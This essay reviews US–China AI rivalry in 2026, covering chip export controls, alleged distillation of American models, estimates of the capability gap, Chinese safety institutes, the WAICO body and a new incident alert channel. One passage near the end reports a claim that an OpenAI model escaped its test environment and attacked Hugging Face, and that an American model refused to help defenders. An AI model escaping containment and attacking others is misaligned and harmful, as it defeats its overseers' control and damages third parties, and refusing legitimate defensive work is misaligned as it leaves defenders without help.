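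Supporters of the controls can accept nearly all of Graylin's evidence, because a two-generation gap and wasted engineering time are what they wanted. He reports their argument, along with congressional projections that China will not have its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200 until 2028. A policy meant to delay China works if China would have been further along without it. Beijing has also held back Chinese labs. When Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing made companies get approval to buy the chips, and in his May essay Graylin cited remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that suggested Nvidia had not sold any.

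### Distillation

Many supporters of controls also think Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation of American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a think tank in Washington, collects Anthropic's accusations. The company attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its model Claude to four Chinese firms, and reports about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are one company's allegations against its competitors. The totals also don't correspond closely to the firms' results, since Moonshot went on to build the strongest Chinese model with less than an eighth of Alibaba's total.

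Graylin had answered this charge in May. He wrote that more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers come from researchers in China, and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. He also argued that nearly every lab distills, but that American companies can catch Chinese labs doing it more easily than Chinese labs can track the use of their open-weight models. Cursor, for example, turned out to have built its own coding model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This shows that China has its own talent and that borrowing goes both ways, but talented researchers can still depend on someone else's models. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark scores alone cannot separate them from the effects of distillation.

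The second half of 2026 offers a better test, because American companies made distillation harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards. Moonshot, however, released a much-improved Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24. The commentator She Zongming calls that model the plainest counterexample to the claim that Chinese labs owe everything to distillation, in an article on whether it had restored their reputation, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). The model does refute that sweeping claim, though Moonshot may have gathered useful data before the safeguards improved.

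How much China depends on the United States also affects American labs' frequent argument, which Graylin dislikes, that they can't accept regulation because China won't slow down. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it takes from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled answers. If China takes much of its capability from the United States, a slowdown by American companies would slow China too. Graylin therefore strengthens the labs' excuse when he stresses China's independence, and hawks weaken it when they stress distillation.

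### How far behind China was in December 2026

Graylin's estimate of a two- or three-month gap was at the optimistic end when he wrote. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Its data ended around the start of 2026. In late May, it estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January.

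Kimi K3 then cast doubt on American estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Axios reported that it beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, which covers the part of a website or app that users see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, still placed it at least four months behind overall, with six as his best guess, and added that each month now brought more progress than before. It did worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. A single estimate in months leaves out differences like this one, which matters most to people worried about security.

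The best current estimate of the gap is Raschka's, from December 3, 2026. He took Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days before his estimate, or about three months. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in early 2025. These figures exclude models that American labs have not released, so the full gap may be larger.

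Others thought the gap was widening. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Large Models Ahead Again?"), published on December 6, the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) cited a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places. Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth, with 47 points to the leader's 65. In October, Artificial Analysis had ranked it fourth, only three points behind the best closed model. New American releases explain some of the fall, but the company had also since revised its test, adding harder reasoning and more real software engineering and scientific work. Qi thinks the revised test better reflects what models are now used for and may have exposed a gap that older tests missed.

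Qi's explanation also challenges Graylin's claim that no threshold matters. Qi suspects that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, is becoming more important than chips or distillation. If so, a three-month lead could grow instead of fading. Graylin's May essay does not address this possibility. His point about commodities has held up only partly. The top position kept passing from one company to another in autumn 2026, but those companies were all American.

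### The November rule on rented chips

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Graylin and Triolo had described this kind of access in July, when Triolo expected Chinese developers to have more Nvidia hardware available outside China by the end of the year.

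The rule also changes how much Graylin's May argument can prove. He took the shrinking gap as evidence that denying compute doesn't work, but Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia's best chips in other countries. Before November, nobody could observe how the labs would manage without that option.

The early reports favor the supporters of controls. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. On Raschka's measure, the gap grows each day until a better Chinese model appears, so slower releases would widen it considerably. If each flagship arrived two months behind and the next came six months later, the gap would swing between two and eight months. With a year between flagships, it would reach 14 months unless another Chinese company released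 a better model in the meantime. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 may now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a dire future for Chinese AI companies under combined pressure from the US government and American AI companies.

Still, these forecasts came from anonymous insiders a week after the rule took effect, and companies in this position have an interest in appearing harmed. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, on November 23. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large, which would fit Graylin's view that scarcity encourages innovation.

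Congress has considered tighter limits on advanced chip exports. In July Graylin told readers to watch the AI OVERWATCH Act, an amendment to the annual defense bill that would write them into law.

Graylin's Chinese contacts most often asked Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, including the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. Graylin suggested a pilot that would conditionally remove a few less sensitive companies, since Washington could check the results and reverse the decision. Huawei was not among the companies his contacts wanted removed, and he reports that it has accepted its listing as permanent.

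## The 2026 report on China's AI safety institutions and its new international body

Besides chips, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which Graylin and colleagues wrote after the Shanghai conference, covers Chinese work on AI safety, an international organization that Beijing founded the day before the conference opened, and the agreements Washington might reach with China. The report is undated, but its editors describe the Trump-Xi summit of September 24 as upcoming, so it appeared between late July and that date.

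### What the authors could see

Graylin, Triolo and Guo attended the 2026 World AI Conference, a government showcase where Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time. Loke added an outside analysis that draws mainly on Xi's speech and earlier Chinese policy. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, describes how the event has followed Shanghai's and Beijing's AI plans since 2018.

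Panels and exhibition stands at such an event are good evidence of how Chinese institutions want foreigners to see them. Private conversations can reveal more, but Graylin ranks his contacts' requests by "frequency and intensity" without saying how many people he spoke to. Anyone willing to talk to a visiting American is also probably keener on cooperation than the average official. Triolo recommended independent testing while on a panel about international cooperation, so he was taking part in the debate he describes. None of the authors reports watching a lab test a model before releasing it.

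### Two accounts of Chinese safety work

Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He reports that the labs follow the rules, find them burdensome and treat safety as compliance. They pay little attention to the misuse of AI for biological or chemical attacks, and the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI is largely absent from their priorities. Several contacts said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would allow China more compute, because labs short of it cut corners on testing. Testing does use compute, but the argument also suits companies that want chips, and Graylin doesn't report that any of them offered to spend the extra compute on testing.

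Triolo describes a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year's conference. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have mostly used it for public safety and social stability. Triolo saw signs that they were starting to use it for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as well. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me." Triolo now thinks foreign observers were wrong to ask where China's AI safety institute was, because Beijing has spread the work across a network.

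In his account, Shanghai builds the testing tools and Beijing works out which risks to test for. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models, so its engineers can study a model's internal workings and its saved versions from different stages of training, which outside testers rarely see. Its OpenCompass platform runs Chinese and foreign models through hundreds of benchmarks, and researchers can use it to compare one generation with the next. At the conference, Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented a single process for testing a model's abilities, safety and tool use throughout its life.

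In Beijing, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance drafts international evaluation standards and ways to grade how well an organization manages safety. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. His group's ForesightSafety Bench covers autonomous AI agents and risks as severe as human extinction.

Triolo concedes that he found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has legal authority to demand a rival's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval. The laboratory also develops models and has commercial operations, so it would be judging its competitors. The existing mandatory check, the CAC's review of public chatbots, concentrates on politically sensitive answers.

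The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin mostly describes companies and regulators, while Triolo describes research institutes. Graylin notes that loss of control is "gaining attention in some safety institutions." They differ over how much the institutes matter. Triolo's case would be much stronger if he gave an example of a Chinese company delaying or changing a model because of an institute's findings.

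### A network built to face outward

Many of the institutes Triolo describes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the association for the Carnegie Endowment. CnAISDA debuted at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing for that role, and because CnAISDA is a network, the government did not have to choose between them. CnAISDA's listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

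CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not test models itself. Some of its members ran their own tests, including checks on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of these tests "sometimes unclear."

They think CnAISDA's leading figures are genuinely worried. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, told the same Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." But they suspect the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. This is a reason to discount some of what Triolo saw. An organization backed for that purpose will be at its best at an international conference, and its performance there is weak evidence of its influence over DeepSeek or Alibaba.

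Their study dates from June 2025, and China's position has changed since. They proposed two tests of CnAISDA's influence at home: how seriously top leaders took the safety of the most advanced AI at that July's conference, and whether concrete commitments followed. Xi met the first test a year late, with a speech at the 2026 conference. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), a podcast recorded in Beijing just after the conference, calls the speech his most extensive statement on AI yet. On the second test, Triolo calls Xi's words on safety "groundbreaking" but reports no new requirements for the companies that build models.

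### WAICO

On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair." The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Cuba and Ethiopia. No major Western democracy signed, but two large democracies outside the West, Brazil and Indonesia, did.

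Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, a modest number for so many countries. He also promised cooperation centers with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

The UN had begun a similar effort ten days earlier with its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable compute. The dialogue received more than 1,500 submissions. In most of theirs, nongovernmental groups put safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity, which is also the aim of WAICO's program.

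Graylin sets out two ways to read this overlap. On the competitive reading, China is setting standards and making poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarizes a Caixin report, is closer to this reading and calls WAICO a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system." On the complementary reading, WAICO and the UN fund would do similar work and could cooperate. Guterres attended the signing, which at least suggests that he did not regard WAICO as hostile.

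Graylin thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intentions and the complementary reading is right about what WAICO would do. He therefore wants the United States to engage with WAICO, for example by becoming an observer, helping to write evaluation standards and making WAICO's programs compatible with the UN fund. He argues that a boycott would leave China to lead on something developing countries want. His case is strongest if WAICO sticks to training and equipment. If it starts setting technical standards, American observers would lend it legitimacy and might have no vote on those standards.

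WAICO's purpose was still open to discussion after the signing. On July 24 the Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) at Tsinghua released a podcast about which gaps WAICO would fill and whether China and the United States could engage with each other through it.

China's National People's Congress Standing Committee ratified the agreement on November 6. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to do so. That count would mean nine more countries had joined since July. Nearly four months after the signing, WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. Graylin had told readers to watch for its first substantive work program and for any OECD member seeking observer status. When he wrote, the UN fund was only a recommendation to the General Assembly.

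### Is openness a strategy or a business decision?

Xi also used his speech to promote open-source AI, and the contributors disagree about why. Loke sees a lasting state strategy, which she traces to 2018, when American sanctions on the telecom company ZTE convinced Xi that China could not count on buying essential technology. Beijing decided to make more of that technology at home while keeping its links to foreign research. The success of DeepSeek's open models then strengthened the case for openness. Loke expects regulators to ban clear misuse and experiment with testing and risk tiers, but she sees little incentive for a blanket ban on open models.

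Lab leaders told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to keep their weights private, and that Alibaba had closed some of its models for business reasons. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the labs depend increasingly on sales abroad, where open weights help them win users. But in July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limiting exports of China's most advanced models. Graylin suggested that the labs might not have known yet, that officials might have disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits might have been narrower than a general move to closed weights.

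On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

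The draft fits the last of Graylin's explanations, and Loke was right that Beijing would avoid a blanket ban. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the registration requirement was in force. But Loke also wrote that openness meant sharing know-how and infrastructure, and that the future of open-weight models was "almost beside the point." That is hard to reconcile with a list of technologies that companies may not freely export. Graylin's commercial explanation fits the draft somewhat better, because the draft protects the labs' sales abroad. It could even make selling access through an API simpler than giving a model away. In either case, a company that wants to release a listed technology openly would now need the state's permission, which the labs had not expected in July.

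### Cooperation between adversaries

The best practical proposal Graylin heard came from a session on AGI cooperation. It borrowed from private international law, which decides whose law applies to matters such as cross-border contracts without requiring countries to have the same laws. China and the United States could likewise keep their own AI rules and agree only on how to connect them. They would share a list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. They would also agree on a set of tests and accept each other's results. Separately, several of Graylin's contacts suggested an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

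The precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of one another, use common signals and stop simulating attacks. Their officers met regularly to go over what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy. Graylin likes it because the two sides signed it while expecting to remain adversaries.

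However, a government may never learn of an accident inside a foreign lab, whereas both crews could see a near miss at sea. Visibility is also uneven, because anyone can test Chinese open-weight models, as the British and American testing bodies did with Kimi K3, while China cannot download the leading American models. Agreed tests would help only if both sides trusted the testers, and the Shanghai laboratory's lack of independence is an obstacle to that trust.

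Graylin presents the skeptics' case fairly. They argue that under each proposal Beijing gives up little and Washington gives up a good deal. Taking companies off American export-control lists would give them real capability in exchange for goodwill. Joint work on "safety" could lend respectability to censorship, which is much of what Chinese regulators mean by the word, and WAICO could present Chinese standards as international ones. Graylin replies that the skeptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences. He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. He thinks shared incident terms, jointly recognized tests and his proposed pilot delisting would all do both.

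Shared terms pass the first part easily because they require almost no concessions, but they don't let anyone check anything. Delisting is harder to defend on his grounds, since Washington can put a company back on a list but cannot recover what the company bought in the meantime. Graylin thinks the more basic obstacle is on the American side. He writes that the United States has no team able to carry out a technical agreement of this kind and no political coalition to sustain one. His Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would keep its word.

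Loke also favors limited coordination, and she cites an incident from that summer. According to Triolo, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Loke notes that defenders turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after an American one refused to help. Chinese labs also distribute their weights through Hugging Face, so an agreement on incidents would have to settle whether Washington should warn Beijing about such an attack.

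### The dialogue and the alert channel

The governments started on something similar within weeks. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20 and kept chip controls out of the discussion. When the summit ended on September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the leaders had reached no formal agreement on AI. But the same day, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day.

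The two announcements show why Graylin wanted a shared vocabulary. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them together. The White House text uses President Trump's preferred name for AI, referring to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents," while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents." A reader who took "superintelligence" in its usual sense could conclude that the American version of the channel doesn't apply to any AI system that exists yet.

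Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Triolo had hoped for something similar. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

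Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed only that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers far more but is much vaguer. Neither side had explained how it would work by November 28, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

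Graylin had predicted that Beijing would respond to proposals about terrorists and criminals, and much less to proposals about losing control of AI. The autumn's agreements don't fit this prediction well, because the channel is for accidents with each country's own models and the military agreement is about keeping humans in charge. Beijing also accepted them without the goodwill signal that his contacts had asked for most often. Washington kept export controls out of the September talks, and its new rule on rented chips took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.
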